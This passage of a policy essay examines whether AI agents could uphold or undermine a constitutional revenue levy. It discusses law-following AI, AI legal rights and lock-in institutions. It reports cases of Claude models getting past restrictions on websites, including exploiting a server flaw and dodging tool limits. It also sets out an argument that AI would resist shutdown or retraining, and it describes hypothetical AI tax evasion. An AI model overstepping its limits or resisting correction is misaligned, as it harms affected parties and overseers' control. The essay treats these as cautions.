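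In September 2025, Albania named an AI system, Diella, as its minister for public procurement. The prime minister kept legal responsibility for Diella, so it did not fully replace a human minister.

Armies have automated fighting more than command. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with ground robots and aerial drones instead of infantry. Human operators controlled the machines remotely and could still have refused to attack.

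The American software company Salesforce cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and its chief executive credited AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who used agents to do market research, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors instead of hiring a small team. Kolt also reports that law firms, courts and governments already use AI extensively.

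In terms of the game, all ten groups still exist, but some have become smaller. This matters because a government can replace or intimidate 100 auditors more easily than 1,000. We can only forecast how quickly the groups will keep shrinking. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of AI, governments might be able to replace most of them within years.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

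Replacing people with AI need not weaken the law if the AI obeys it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which serves its owner but refuses to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and warn that a government staffed mainly by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that comply.

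Older proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code. Current AI can read statutes and court rulings in ordinary language, look up changes in the law and ask a lawyer about hard cases. Designing AI to obey the law also matters because suing after a violation often fails against governments, whose officials have legal immunity for much of what they do.

Law-following AI could make the fund safer than it was with human staff. Suppose six AI groups refuse any illegal order, whatever the other groups do. The government loses 20 for each group that refuses, so it would lose 120 even if every human gave in, which is more than the fund is worth to it. The four human groups can count on those six refusals, so they have good reason to refuse too, and if all four do, the loss rises to 200.

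However, all six AI groups might run on the same model. A government that persuaded or forced the developer to change that model would gain the cooperation of all six at once, whereas it would have to persuade six groups of people separately. If two developers each supplied three groups, corrupting one developer would leave three AI groups and four human ones to refuse. Seven refusals cost 140, so the seizure would still fail. MacAskill recommends buying military AI from several providers, and the same reasoning applies to tax offices and payment systems.

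O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings obey a broad set of laws, "such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law". That set might not include the levy in the example clause if it were in an ordinary statute. Lawmakers could put the levy in the constitution or expressly name it among the rules that government AI must obey.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the idea of giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. It finds a parallel in Spanish law, which already taxes some entities that are not legal persons, including an inheritance that no heir has accepted yet. A legislature could therefore make an AI agent responsible for filing honest accounts without first deciding whether it has rights. The research is at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe,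 Winter and colleagues, May 2026) still described such agents only as "plausibly desirable".

### Promises that an owner's AI could break

AI henchmen would make a company's promises to share harder to believe, because others could foresee how the company might break those promises without being caught. Suppose a mining company agrees to the 10% levy and tells its AI to maximise the shareholders' wealth. The AI could set up businesses that nobody connects with the company, mine through them and send the proceeds straight to the shareholders. The company's own accounts would accurately show nothing to tax.

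If all the company's agents followed the law, the promise would regain some credibility. A neutral inspector would have to check the agents before the company used them, under rules that protected the company's trade secrets. The agreement could require agents to apply the stricter reading of any unclear term, so that they would not deduct a cost unless the terms clearly allowed it. The tax office would also need AI lawyers as good as the company's, because otherwise the company might win in court without breaking any law.

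AI agents do not yet reliably stop at restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

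Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Claude's actions were unintended, which makes them different from a crime ordered by an owner, but they are still a bad sign for a levy. An agent that gets around a small fee to finish a task might also treat a $4 billion payment as an obstacle. The report does not show how often this happens or how often human employees do the same. A government that plans to rely on law-following agents should first test them on tasks that are much easier to finish by breaking a rule.

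### Giving AI a reason to keep the law

Law-following AI depends on developers being able to control an AI's goals. Salib and Goldstein assume instead that AI systems will have goals that differ from ours. A company that owns such a system will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system will have reason to resist. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off. A promise to leave it alone is hard to believe, because humans cannot guarantee that they will keep it as AI becomes more capable. The two sides cannot rely on a peace contract either, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue.

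Their answer is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides gain from many small trades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose that peaceful trade is worth 2 a year to each side, and that each values every year's gain at 80% of the previous year's. Trade adds 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10, so mutual peace is worth 13 to each side, compared with 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, but neither would gain by breaking the peace first.

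The argument holds only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI could be better at every task and still buy human work. If an hour of an AI's computing time earns $1,000 designing refineries, it should pay a person $40 to do an hour's inspection that it could do itself. This holds as long as computing time is scarce. The peace also depends on how much an attacker would gain. If a surprise attack were worth 20 instead of 5, trade worth 10 would no longer prevent it, just as ten refusals could not protect a fund worth 1,000.

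Trade gives the parties more reason to uphold property and contract law than to uphold the example clause. Both sides gain from a trade, but the clause's levy takes $4 billion from the mine's owner and gives the owner nothing directly in return. Salib and Goldstein distrust promises of this kind because one side gains only what the other loses. An AI that owned a mine might therefore defend contract law but try to abolish the levy. Lawmakers could respond by having courts protect only owners who pay the levy. If enforceable contracts were worth $10 billion a year to the owner, paying $4 billion to keep them would make sense. Lawmakers would also have to write the clause so that an AI counts as an owner and owes the levy.

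### Institutions that could last for millions of years

AI could preserve old rules as well as threaten them. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI able to do everything a person can would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. One of its examples is ensuring that future decisions are democratic.

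Institutions have often changed because their members died, rebelled or came to want something else. An AI institution could store its founding rules in many places and use error correction to keep every copy exact. In a hard case, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also put the question to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and go with the majority. If each of 11 systems was wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. The calculation fails if all 11 share the same flaw, as copies of one model might.

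A space fund run this way would not drift from its purpose or gradually accept worse accounts, but it might enforce a bad rule too strictly. Human officials often use their discretion to soften an outdated law. A system that applied the original definition of "per person" exactly could exclude digital minds for as long as it lasted.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. They also assume that developers will have learned to give AI the goals they intend. In their main case, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself, though Finnveden and colleagues think it might be stable with less support. The institution might have to watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to settle empty parts of space.

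A single country's sharing rule has no such backing. An AI institution could guard the fund against its own staff, but a much stronger foreign state could still overpower it. The strongest government could protect the fund, but it is also the one the rule most needs to restrain.

### Who controls the AI, and what if parliament repeals the rule?

Whoever trains an AI can usually decide whom it obeys. MacAskill expects that, by default, the board of the project that builds superintelligence would have the final say on unclear founding rules for the AI and on any changes to them. Such a board might have to rule on the meaning of "net value", which is unclear. If the board belonged to a company that also mined asteroids, the company could influence its own tax assessment through the tax office's software. The tax office should therefore buy its AI from a company that does not owe the levy, and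 no ministry should be able to change the system's instructions alone. The law could require both a court and the fund's elected trustees to approve each change and publish it.

Even an AI that nobody has tampered with would not protect the clause from lawful repeal. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to keep track of changes in the law. If 51 of 100 members of parliament vote to repeal a levy in an ordinary statute, the agent should stop collecting it, because it would no longer have legal authority to take the money.

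El Salvador shows how hard it could be to draw the line. A law-following AI might have refused to recognise the judges the legislature irregularly appointed in 2021, but that would have meant settling a constitutional dispute between elected politicians and a court. An AI that deferred to whoever sat on the court would have accepted the ruling that let Bukele run again. Neither AI would have had a clear reason to object to the later change in the amendment procedure, because that change was made under the old rules.

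AI could also help bring about the repeal. Kolt points out that AI agents will write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it, so they will help shape the rules that bind them. A mining company could have its agents draft hundreds of small amendments to the rules on deductions, each legal and too technical to attract attention.

Human officials can resist a lawful repeal by warning journalists, resigning together or striking until the government backs down, whereas a law-following AI would not. If a country replaced all of these officials with perfectly law-abiding AI, it would be well protected against a government that stole the fund, but fewer people would be in a position to obstruct a government that abolished it lawfully. The rules for changing the clause would then matter more. Requiring a two-thirds majority or a second vote after an election would give voters time to object,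 provided that people still ran the election or could check the count for themselves.
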